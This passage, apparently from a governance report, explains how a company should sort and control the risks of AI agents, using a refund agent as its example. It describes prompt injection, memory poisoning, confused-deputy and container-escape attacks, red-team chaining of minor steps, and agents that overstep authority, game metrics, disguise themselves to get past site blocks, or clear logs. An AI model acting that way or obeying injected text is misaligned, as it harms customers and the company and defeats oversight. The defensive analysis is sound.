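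The legal duty can still apply when the control fails. Reed and colleagues describe an automated scoring system, used by the Dutch tax authority, that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. A company that blamed its agent for a similar result would probably fail too, although the Dutch system was not an agent in the sense used here.

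### Combining the two answers

An amplified risk can defeat its old control, and an old control can still limit an agency risk.

| | The existing control still works | The agent breaks the control's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Amplified risk** | The agent miscalculates and tries to refund £600 on a £60 order. The payment system already rejects refunds larger than the original payment. | A reply contains another customer's address. The control was an employee reading the reply. |
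| **Agency risk** | The agent tries to delete old orders to free up space. The database already limits customer-service accounts to reading orders. | The agent adds £2 to every refund. A supervisor checks 20 a week and finds each within policy. |

The deletion example shows that an agency risk doesn't always need a new control. Access rights are much older than AI agents. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, GovTech values them because they contain the damage even when an agent has been compromised or behaves unexpectedly. The shop needs to test that the access limit applies to the agent's login, but it doesn't need to buy anything.

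The cause question mainly helps decide who owns a risk. An amplified risk can usually stay with the team that already handles the harm, while an agency risk may have no owner yet. The control question determines what the owner has to do. If the shop used only the cause question, it would leave the address leak under the old privacy control, because privacy is an amplified risk that already has an entry.

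The answers are separate but related. Many controls on AI output depend on a person reading it first, and the answer to the cause question shows what happens without that person. If autonomy accounts for a large share of a risk, that is a reason to check the control carefully, but it doesn't prove that the control has failed.

### Degree, scale and mixed causes

One objection is that a sharp line between amplified and agency risks must be artificial because agency comes in degrees. Research supports that premise. Shavit and colleagues say there is no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues for describing AI risks along several dimensions instead of in fixed categories, and places the source of a risk on a spectrum from humans to AI.

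The cause question, however, compares a system with a more restricted version of itself, so it can be answered without deciding whether the system is an agent. The result can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent already needs approval for refunds above £200, the two versions differ only in how they handle smaller refunds.

The cut-offs are still arbitrary. A shop might treat a share above 95% as an agency risk, but no principle explains why 94% should be different, so it should record the estimate next to the label. A borderline label matters less than it seems because the owner has to answer the control question either way. Chin points to psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent for combining a scale with categories.

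If an agent makes the same mistake thousands of times, the result seems to be more than a larger version of the old risk. Chan and colleagues note that individually minor actions can add up to destructive and lasting harm. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

Often the objection is really about whether the control still works. An employee can correct two wrong replies a day but not 2,000, and asking the control question will reveal that. The harm to each customer is the same as before, so the privacy or customer-service team still has the relevant expertise.

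Sometimes, though, the larger version of a risk harms someone or something that the smaller version didn't. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent accept every request. One wrong refund costs the shop £60. At 1,000 requests a day, the fault costs £180,000 over a three-day weekend, and the shop may be unable to pay its suppliers. Employees approving each refund would make some mistakes, but they would notice that no request was being refused long before the money ran out. The single wrong refund is an amplified risk, while running out of cash unnoticed is an agency risk and should have its own entry. The objection is therefore right in some cases, which can be found by asking who suffers the harm.

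One objection to sorting risks this way is that most real harms have more than one cause. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the purchase, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

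The cause question is whether the harm would still happen if the agent needed approval to act, so answering it doesn't require deciding which of them is to blame. A user who had to approve the ticket would refuse it, so this is an agency risk however a court might divide the responsibility. The objection is stronger when one entry in the register covers several routes to the same harm.

### Splitting a mixed entry

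Suppose the shop has an entry called "refund paid to the wrong person". The shop expects 40 such payments a year at £60 each, a loss of £2,400. In 30 of them, the model confuses two customers with similar names. In the other 10, a refund to the original card fails, so the agent searches old messages for a bank account and pays the money there, but the account belongs to somebody else.

If employees approved every payment, they might catch 18 of the 30 name errors and all 10 payments to the unfamiliar accounts. That would leave 12 of the 40, so the share due to autonomy is 70% and the whole entry looks amplified. Unless it split the entry, the shop would probably leave it with the customer-service manager, who would improve name matching but do nothing about the bank accounts.

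| | Wrong customer selected | Money sent by another route |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Two similar names | Agent works around a failed card refund |
| Expected each year | 30 payments, £1,800 | 10 payments, £600 |
| Remaining with approval | 12 | 0 |
| Kind | Amplified | Agency |
| Existing control | Employee compares name and order number | Staff handbook says to refund the original card |
| Broken assumption | A person reads the output first | The steps are fixed |
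| Change needed | Order search requires both to match | Payment function refuses any other account |
| Owner | Customer-service manager | Head of payments |

To split an entry, the shop writes down each route from cause to action to harm. If approval would make a large difference to one route and little to another, or if the routes need different controls, each gets its own entry. The shop then divides the expected incidents between the entries, so it counts no payment twice and the losses here still add up to £2,400. If the same owner and control cover both routes, splitting them only adds paperwork.

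Splitting doesn't work when the harm requires both causes at once. Chin distinguishes risks that follow a direct path from those in which small failures interact, even though each part appears to work as intended. Chin suggests analysing the second type with methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control and affect one another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also argues for studying agents as whole systems. IMDA's support and revenue agents, which work against each other, should therefore share one entry, owned by someone with the authority to change both.

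### Why "never seen before" is a poor test

Some agency risks are old, so whether a risk was seen before agents arrived doesn't settle which kind it is. Chan and colleagues describe a system, documented in 2016, that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but trained it to maximise its score, and it left the course to circle indefinitely, collecting points. The refund agent that closes complaints without answering them has the same fault, since it improves the number it was given and neglects the purpose behind it. Calling this risk familiar because a game-playing system had the same fault ten years ago wouldn't help the shop, which still needs to check that closed complaints have answers.

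A risk can also be unfamiliar to a company without being an agency risk. A shop that has never used AI may be surprised to find copied text in its agent's replies, but taking away the agent's power to act wouldn't reduce the problem. The right response is to ask someone who already handles copyright.

Novelty also depends on what people have reported so far, as Microsoft's definition showed. But it does affect the estimate of likelihood. A shop with three years of privacy incidents can count them, but for a failure it has never experienced, it has to rely on tests, other companies' incidents and judgement. It should enter a range in the register, such as one to 20 incidents a year, and narrow that range as the agent's logs accumulate.

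## Extending privacy, fairness and intellectual-property controls

When a company starts using an AI agent, the people who own its risk-register entries for privacy, bias and intellectual property can keep most of their existing work. They need to find each step in a control that relied on an employee and replace it with one that doesn't.

Their expertise has limits, though. Even if the specialist had no objections, because the data was secure, the groups were treated equally or the licence allowed the copying, the shop might still object to what the agent did. In that case, the remaining problem is an unauthorised action and needs its own entry.

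### Privacy when the agent chooses what to fetch

With a drafting system, the shop decides in advance what personal data the model will see. An employee copies in the customer's message and the order details, and the privacy team can describe the whole data flow on one page. This makes it fairly easy to follow two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart. *Purpose limitation* means collecting data for specified purposes and not reusing it for incompatible ones. *Data minimisation* means using only the data the purpose requires.

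An agent that chooses its own steps also chooses which data to read. To decide whether the December headphones qualify for a refund, it might search two years of the customer's messages and find one that mentions her hearing loss. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and the shop never intended to use any. The agent's reply may be correct and reveal nothing about her health, so a filter on outgoing replies would not detect the problem.

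Data protection authorities in the UK, Spain and Turkey had published documents on agents by mid-March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. The French authority, CNIL, followed in July. All four start from existing law. CNIL (2026) wrote with France's AI and Digital Council that agents strain the GDPR's basic principles but that those principles remain essential. The EU's AI Act, which CNIL expects to apply in full in 2027, has no rules specific to agents, so a company gains little by waiting for it.

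The UK's ICO lists over-broad purposes, excessive data, and unintended use or inference of sensitive data, such as health information, among the novel risks from agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's report is not formal guidance. The report does state that organisations remain responsible for the compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or integrate.

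The Spanish data protection authority AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes agents as a means of processing personal data, and notes that one agent can serve several kinds of processing. A privacy assessment of the shop's agent for refunds therefore wouldn't cover using the same agent to send marketing emails. Adding an agent to an existing process will often change the processing enough to require a new assessment, according to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026).

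The company must also work out who is the *controller*, deciding why and how to use the data, and who is a *processor*, handling it on the controller's behalf. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the AEPD considers this harder when an agent acts autonomously.

The table applies the main duties to the refund agent.

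| Existing duty | What an agent changes | How the shop could extend its control |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | An instruction such as "resolve the complaint" covers almost any use of data | Record a separate purpose for each task |
| Data minimisation | The agent decides what to look up | Provide a search that returns only what a refund needs |
| Storage limits | Memory can outlast the conversation | Put an expiry date on every stored note |
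| Access and deletion rights | A customer's data may sit in memory, logs and outside tools | Use one customer number across all three |
| Controller and processor roles | The agent can bring in an outside service partway through a task | Approve services in advance, with a contract for each |

Telling the agent to look only at relevant data leaves the model to judge what is relevant. It is more reliable to limit what the agent's search can return. If a customer record has 40 fields and a refund decision needs six, the shop can build an order search that returns only those six and give the agent no other access to the database. Some honest requests will need more data, such as when a customer says she reported a fault in November. For these, the shop could add a search limited to messages about that order, or pass the case to an employee.

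### Personal data in memory and outside tools

A retention schedule sets out when to delete personal data and usually lists the databases that hold it, but it may not mention the agent's memory. Suppose the refund agent notes that a customer "returns things after hospital stays". She asks the shop to delete her data, and it deletes her account and orders but not the note. If she shops there again, the agent may read the note before deciding on her next refund.

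The AEPD's measures include dividing memory into compartments, setting strict retention periods and switching storage off. A refund agent loses little if it forgets each customer when the case closes. The choice is harder for a personal assistant. CNIL says that agents need detailed and constantly updated knowledge of their users to work and improve, so storage limits restrict the feature that makes the assistant useful. A company offering one should at least be able to explain what each kind of stored information improves, and delete what it can't justify.

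Deleting a customer's data also leaves in place any general rule the agent has stored, such as "customers in this postcode often claim that parcels never arrived". The shop could prevent this by letting the agent store only facts linked to a customer number. Logs can hold as much personal data as memory does, so the shop might keep records of functions called, order numbers and amounts for a long time, but delete the text of conversations sooner.

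The shop also needs to check personal data when the agent calls an outside tool. The AEPD lists measures such as approved catalogues of services and controls on what an agent passes to them. If a courier function has fields only for a name and address, the agent can't use it to send the customer's whole complaint, but a free-text field for delivery notes would make that possible. Even with a careful design, the shop still depends on how the provider handles the data it receives.

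An agent product can have privacy problems that the agent doesn't cause. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action, filed in November 2026, over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The plaintiffs allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history, even when they hadn't opened the AI assistant. No court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, this is a familiar risk, and removing the assistant's power to act wouldn't stop the transfers. The useful control is to check what the browser sends.

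The privacy team can deal with an agent that reads, keeps or reveals too much during its assigned task. But an agent trying to avoid a fraudulent refund might register the shop with an identity-checking company and upload 300 customers' names. Even if that company protects the data perfectly, the agent has acted without authorisation, because nobody at the shop decided to run identity checks or accept the company's terms. The shop is still responsible for this under data protection law, but preventing it means stopping the agent from opening accounts, which is probably not the privacy team's job.

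### Fairness when the agent allocates money, time or access

Companies usually test a chatbot for bias by comparing what it writes. Testers might send pairs of messages that differ only in the customer's name and look for a colder tone or worse advice. This makes sense when an employee reads the text and then decides what the customer gets. An agent also makes that decision, so it can give some customers less while writing to everyone equally politely.

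Microsoft's example of a calendar agent that favours staff in the United States shows how tests that check only an agent's text can miss unfair treatment. Suppose the agent arranges 100 calls one summer and puts 80 of them at 9 a.m. in New York, which is 2 p.m. in London and 9 p.m. in Singapore. Each invitation is courteous and each call has a good reason, but the Singapore staff have 80 calls at night. The company could find this pattern by counting the calls outside each office's working hours, and then add a rule that rotates the inconvenient times.

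The fairness owner therefore needs to audit the agent's completed actions as well as testing its outputs. For a refund agent, the owner would record who asked, what the agent decided, how much it paid and how long it took. The record should include refusals and conversations that ended without a decision.

Suppose the shop lets the agent use its discretion when a customer misses the returns deadline. In one month the agent handles 500 late requests in English and approves 300, or 60%. It also handles 500 in Polish and approves 210, or 42%. The usual comparison divides the lower rate by the higher one:

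42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

US employers have long screened hiring decisions with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers employment, so it has no legal force over the shop's refunds, but a ratio of 0.70 is low enough to justify an investigation. To reach 0.80, the agent would have had to approve 240 of the Polish requests, and Polish speakers would still have received 60 fewer refunds than English speakers.

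### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio doesn't explain why the rates differ. Suppose the shop divides the same requests by how late they were:

| | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days late | 280 of 400 approved (70%) | 154 of 220 approved (70%) |
| More than 30 days late | 20 of 100 approved (20%) | 56 of 280 approved (20%) |
| All requests | 300 of 500 approved (60%) | 210 of 500 approved (42%) |

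The agent treated equally late requests the same in both languages. Polish speakers got fewer approvals because more of their requests were very late. The process may still be unfair. The shop may have published its returns policy only in English, so that Polish speakers learned about the deadline too late. In that case, translating the policy would help more than retraining the agent. Or the agent may have caused the delay by asking Polish speakers for extra documents.

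The result also depends on which requests the shop counts. If another 100 Polish speakers gave up before the agent reached a decision and the shop counts their requests, the agent approved 210 of 600, and the ratio falls to 0.58. With small groups, a single decision can change the result. If the agent approves six of ten requests from one group and four of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more approval in the second group raises it to 0.83.

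The ratio can be high even when refusal rates differ seriously. If the agent approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, well above the threshold, yet people in the second group are five times as likely to be refused. The ratio also doesn't measure how much customers received or how long they waited, so a £5 voucher after a fortnight counts the same as a £60 refund after a day.

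Paired tests help here because they change one thing at a time. The shop can disconnect the payment function, submit the same late request in English and Polish, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, language is affecting the decision. If it doesn't, the shop still needs the audit, because the explanation may lie in the real requests or in steps the agent takes only in live use.

Some unfairness will remain hard to measure, because the shop would need data on ethnicity or disability to compare approval rates, and it has good privacy reasons not to hold that data. If it guessed these characteristics from names or messages, it would be inferring sensitive data, which the ICO describes as a risk. The fairness and privacy owners may have to settle for comparisons by language and region, along with test accounts or a survey of volunteers.

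The law on automated decisions may also apply. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about a £60 refund probably doesn't have such effects, but a refusal of credit may. The ICO expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions, and it is updating its guidance on them because of changes in UK law. An agent that gradually takes on more consequential decisions could become subject to these rules even if its model stays the same.

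The fairness owner should handle biased refund decisions as long as the shop has asked the agent to make refund decisions. But if the agent starts ranking customers by how likely they are to complain online, and makes the quiet ones wait, it is taking an unauthorised action. The ranking may well be biased, but the shop would object even if every group waited equally long on average, because it never asked the agent to decide who should wait. Correcting the bias would still leave the agent making that decision without authorisation.

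### Confidential material and copied work

Controls on intellectual property often depend on employees. Staff learn not to paste confidential documents into a chatbot, and someone checks new material before the company publishes it.

An agent can reveal a secret through a search query. Suppose the shop asks its agent to compare suppliers, and the agent types into a public search engine, "Is £31.40 a good wholesale price for these headphones?" The shop's confidential price is now in another company's records. This happened without an attack, though attackers can also obtain secrets through prompt injection. In the EU and the US, trade-secret protection depends on the owner taking reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so careless handling can weaken the shop's legal position as well as its bargaining position.

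A filter that looks for confidential documents will miss a confidential price in a search query. Keeping secrets away from any agent that can use the open internet is safer. An agent that contacts suppliers could call a function that compares an offer with the confidential price and returns only "higher" or "lower". The agent can still work out the price by testing enough different offers, so the function also needs a limit on how often the agent can call it.

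An agent can also miss a licence check when it copies code. Suppose an agent that maintains the shop's website copies a useful function from a public repository into a plugin and publishes the plugin. If the function is under the GNU General Public License, the shop can use it, but anyone who distributes software built on it must offer the source code under the same licence. A developer would normally check this before release. The shop can make the publishing system run a licence scan and reject anything that fails, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent. The agent should also record where each piece of code came from when it copies it, because the origin is much harder to establish later.

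The scan won't recognise code that the agent has rewritten, and ordinary text rarely has a licence marker. Copied text is a familiar risk, but the harm is larger when the agent publishes on its own, because it can put the same paragraph on 400 product pages before the copyright owner complains. The shop can delete the pages but can't remove the copies that others have made.

In a dispute over training data, a US appeals court refused on 2 December 2026 to revisit its decision against a defunct legal research startup (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The startup had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyrights by using headnotes from its Westlaw service to train an AI system. The infringement happened during the system's development, so it doesn't depend on whether the system could later act.

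The role of the person responsible for intellectual-property controls doesn't extend to an agent publishing something that nobody wanted published. Suppose the agent can't fix a fault in the shop's pricing software, so it posts the code online to ask for help. The shop may own all the code, so posting it infringes no one's copyright, and the code may contain no secrets. But the agent still made a decision that belonged to the shop.

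### Amazon, Perplexity and entry to other companies' sites

Some companies ban agents from their websites. Disputes over these bans can resemble intellectual-property cases because the agent often reads product listings and other content. Amazon's case against Perplexity, however, is about authorised access to computers and accounts.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying the agent and of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued on 4 November. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction*, Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

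In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. The main difficulty was that customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts but Amazon had not. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, under the ruling, an agent might break the law by entering an account against the site owner's wishes even if the user had agreed.

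The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that they reached this conclusion because requests to Amazon came from the user's browser and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

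The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before them, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and they left Amazon free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal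 Bid*, 2026). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

Perplexity's success on appeal gives little reassurance to companies that use agents. If the user is the one who accesses a site, a shop that sends an agent to a supplier's website may be that user. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. The judges were concerned that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability. Hiring an intermediary may not remove the risk either. In a separate case over scraping (the automated collection of data from websites), a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, one of Perplexity's alleged suppliers. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that it didn't help Oxylabs that it also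 offers its services for legitimate purposes or that it is based in Lithuania.

Existing controls on website use assume that an employee will see a notice or login screen and ask whether to continue. An agent needs a list of the sites it may enter and the accounts it may use there. Someone should read each site's terms before adding it to the list, and again when the terms change. The agent should also identify itself. According to Constantin, one of Amazon's objections to Muse, Meta's assistant, is that it doesn't. Meta says that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment details, but this doesn't answer that objection.

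The list won't cover every situation, because a site's owner can decide to bar the agent while it is using the site. In September 2026, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the site's conditions. The shop's agent should stop at such a message and tell an employee. If it continues by disguising itself as an ordinary browser, it has taken an unauthorised action, even if it was only looking up a price that anyone could read. If the shop's developers built in the disguise, the decision was theirs, and the shop should treat it as a failure of its own management rather than a risk that came from the agent.

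## Security: what existing controls cover and where they stop

Security risks are the hardest to sort because an attacker can use the agent's own power to act. For example, a thief can exploit a shop's agent that pays refunds. Companies have protected payment systems from thieves for decades, and much of what they learned still applies. But the theft can look like a risk that exists only because the system acts, since many such thefts would stop if the shop took away the agent's power to pay refunds.

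### How outside text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. The shop's returns policy, the customer's message and the words on an attached receipt all reach it in the same form, and prompt injection exploits this. Developers can train the model to prioritize the shop's instructions, but training only makes mistakes less frequent.

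Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it by sending a customer's input to the database separately from the command, so the database treats the input only as data. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate data from instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, therefore advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP wants developers to limit what the model can do and where its outputs can go.

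Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments outside the company. The employee does not click on anything suspicious, and Copilot uses only the access the employee already has.

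The *confused deputy* problem, in which a trusted program misuses its rights for someone else, can arise without any hidden text. Suppose the refund agent can open every customer's account, but a temporary worker in marketing can't open any. The worker asks the agent for the addresses of everyone who bought headphones, and the agent supplies them because it has access to the accounts and nothing checks whether the worker does too.

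Prompt injection gets an instruction into the system, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose rights the system uses to carry it out. A poisoned receipt that triggers a refund involves both, but the two problems need different fixes. If the agent could use only the rights of the person asking, the marketing worker would get nothing, but EchoLeak would still work because the employee who asked for the summary was entitled to read those emails.

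### Who chose the action

The cause question can give misleading answers for attacks. Suppose that in one year fraudsters send the shop 30 receipts with hidden text, each designed to obtain a £60 refund. Employees who had to approve every payment might stop 27 and miss three that looked plausible. The share due to autonomy is 90%, so this is an amplified risk.

Suppose hidden text in another receipt makes the agent email the customer list to a stranger. An employee would refuse every time, so the share is 100% and this counts as an agency risk. Both attacks use the same technique, but the shop might move the second entry away from the security team, which knows the most about that technique.

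The shop can avoid this by asking first who chose the action. In an agency risk, the agent both chooses the action and carries it out, but in an attack the outsider chooses it. The shop should therefore treat an outsider steering the agent as mainly an amplified risk, even when the share is 100%. It should still record the share, because a high figure shows how much the old arrangement depended on an employee.

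When there is no attacker, the cause question applies as before, and an agent that exceeds its authority is an agency risk. The US agencies made a similar distinction when they defined control incidents.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case with no apparent attacker. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user wanted the booking but hadn't explicitly approved this method. If an outsider had planted an instruction to remove that customer, the effect on the waiting list would have been the same, but there would have been an intruder for the gym to find.

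Some attacks involve both kinds of risk because an outsider supplies only an aim and the agent chooses a harmful way to pursue it. For example, an outsider might plant an instruction to get a refund as quickly as possible, and the agent might cancel other customers' refunds to shorten the queue. The shop should ask whether an honest request could have led to the same action. In this case it could, because an impatient customer could also ask for a quick refund, so the shop needs an agency entry for the cancellations as well as a security entry for the planted text.

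### What attackers have achieved

In Microsoft's 2025 paper on agent failures, Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's memory. They ran the test on an email assistant, using 30 emails. The attack succeeded in four of the ten cases where it was relevant. The success rate rose to more than 80% once they told the assistant to consult its memory.

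Both figures are rough because there are so few cases. The increase still makes sense, since a planted instruction has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. A change meant to make an assistant more helpful can therefore make it easier to attack, so the shop should repeat its security tests after changing how the assistant uses memory.

That result dates from 2025 and covers only one assistant. In the attacks behind Microsoft's 2026 update, instructions hidden in outside content were still the red team's most reliable way in. The team often combined them with memory poisoning, so one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. Microsoft reports success rates in words such as "high frequency" rather than percentages, so its findings can't be compared directly with the 40% and 80% from 2025. They show that the attack still works, but not how much the average agent has improved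 at resisting it.

Several of the successful attacks would get past a control that checks one action at a time. The red team reached harmful results through a series of steps that each looked too minor to need review. In some engagements, it used a piece of outside content to steal data or gain access to other systems, with no human action after the agent was started. Many of the most damaging attacks required first learning what tools the agent had or when it needed approval, and the team could often find this out by asking the agent.

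A red team chooses its targets and keeps trying until something works. Its results are good evidence of what a determined attacker can do, but not of how often a shop will face one.

The tools around agents also have many ordinary security flaws. The vulnerability totals for Model Context Protocol software and OpenClaw count weaknesses rather than attacks, and such totals tend to rise when more people look for flaws. Microsoft's other OpenClaw figures are more worrying. Within a week of OpenClaw's launch, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and other credentials. OpenClaw's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Security teams already know how to deal with stolen credentials and malicious downloads, which supports treating these as amplified risks.

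Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, although a ranking by raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. This is plausible, but the two rankings would also differ if practitioners overestimated the risk. The databases may also record some injections only as the data leaks they caused. The shop shouldn't enter a low likelihood just because public cases are rare, since testing its own agent would give it better evidence.

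### Controls that carry over

Five established controls still apply to agents, though each has to cover something more.

*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access it needs. With an agent, it also matters when that access is checked. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a customer support agent whose permissions are checked only at startup. An attacker compromises its scheduling tool, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking each request and granting extra access only for the task in hand. For example, the refund agent might get permission to refund a single order, and that permission would expire when the case closes. This won't stop a fraudster who persuades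 the agent to pay an ordinary £60 refund, since that is within its permissions.

*Separate identities* give each agent its own login and secret keys, so the shop can see which agent acted and shut it off without stopping the others. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful key to a company's code. During a handover, the key passes to another agent that should have less access, and an attacker uses that agent to publish or delete the code. Some agents create temporary agents to do part of a task, and these need identities too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any others. But an identity check only shows which agent sent a request, not whether hidden text prompted the agent to send it.

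*Logging* must now cover what the agent read, which tools it called, and any changes to its memory or permissions. A record of payments alone wouldn't explain a refund caused by a note planted three weeks earlier. The log also needs protection from the agent. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider adds a request to clear the firewall logs to a routine job, and the agent has enough access to clear them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person approves it.

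Even a complete log can be hard to use. Agents generate long, repetitive records, and an action that an attacker caused looks legitimate when it appears under a trusted agent's name. Some tools also operate where the company has no monitoring. Detecting a gradual attack requires analysing a whole session, which Microsoft found most of the systems it tested could not do.

*Supplier checks* have to cover ordinary language as well as code, because an agent chooses a tool partly by reading a description of what it does. A malicious supplier can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a sentence in that description, and a scan of the tool's code would find nothing wrong. A description can also mislead without containing a hidden instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If one courier's tool "books deliveries"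 and another's is "the most trusted way to send a parcel", the agent may choose the second even if it costs more.

The agencies suggest a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language. Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory for every agent that includes its plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions. Someone at the shop should then read any change in wording before the agent can use the new version. These steps don't cover the tool's replies, which the agent also reads. The replies change with every call, so nobody can approve them in advance, and the shop has to check them automatically as they arrive.

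*Isolation* limits how far damage can spread. A common method is to run risky code in a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, but the protection depends on the container's settings. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, in which a web page led the agent to run a harmful script in its container. Because the container was badly configured, the script reached the computer outside it.

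The shop can also split reading and acting between two agents. One would read the customer's message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list. The other, which never sees the message, would check the order and pay the refund. Hidden text can't pass through a field that accepts only an order number, but a false order number can, so the second agent must check who placed the order and whether it qualifies for a refund.

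### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the *Careful adoption* guidance on 1 May 2026. Their main organisational advice is to manage AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed this recommendation first.

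The agencies divide the risks into five categories:

- *Privilege*: an agent has too much access, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- *Design and configuration*: the organisation builds or sets up the system insecurely, for example with poor separation between agents.
- *Behaviour*: an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people, shows unexpected abilities or follows an attacker's instructions.
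- *Structural*: a fault or attack spreads through connected agents, tools and suppliers.
- *Accountability*: people can't trace what caused an action or who should answer for it.

The agencies give no total number of risks, so any total quoted elsewhere depends on how someone counted the headings and examples.

Secondary accounts differ on the categories. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) also lists five key risks, but three of them (weaknesses inherited from language models, more places to attack, and greater complexity) come from the guidance's preliminary discussion. The other two cover privilege and accountability. Behaviour isn't on the list, so a company that built its risk register from this summary could miss the category with the clearest risks from autonomous action. The agencies' examples of behaviour risks include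 an agent that has to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

The behaviour category still needs splitting, because it groups that agent with those that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The shop can separate the two kinds by asking who chose the action.

The agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent that can read customers' addresses and make payments arguably falls outside that limit, even though each refund is small.

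### What OWASP carried over

OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for language-model applications and, since December 2025, a separate list of ten for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered "excessive agency" but wanted to examine the security of agents in more depth.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has expanded its mapping between the two lists. The simpler table below uses the definitions to match each agent risk with its closest equivalent in the 2026 language-model list, which is set out in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

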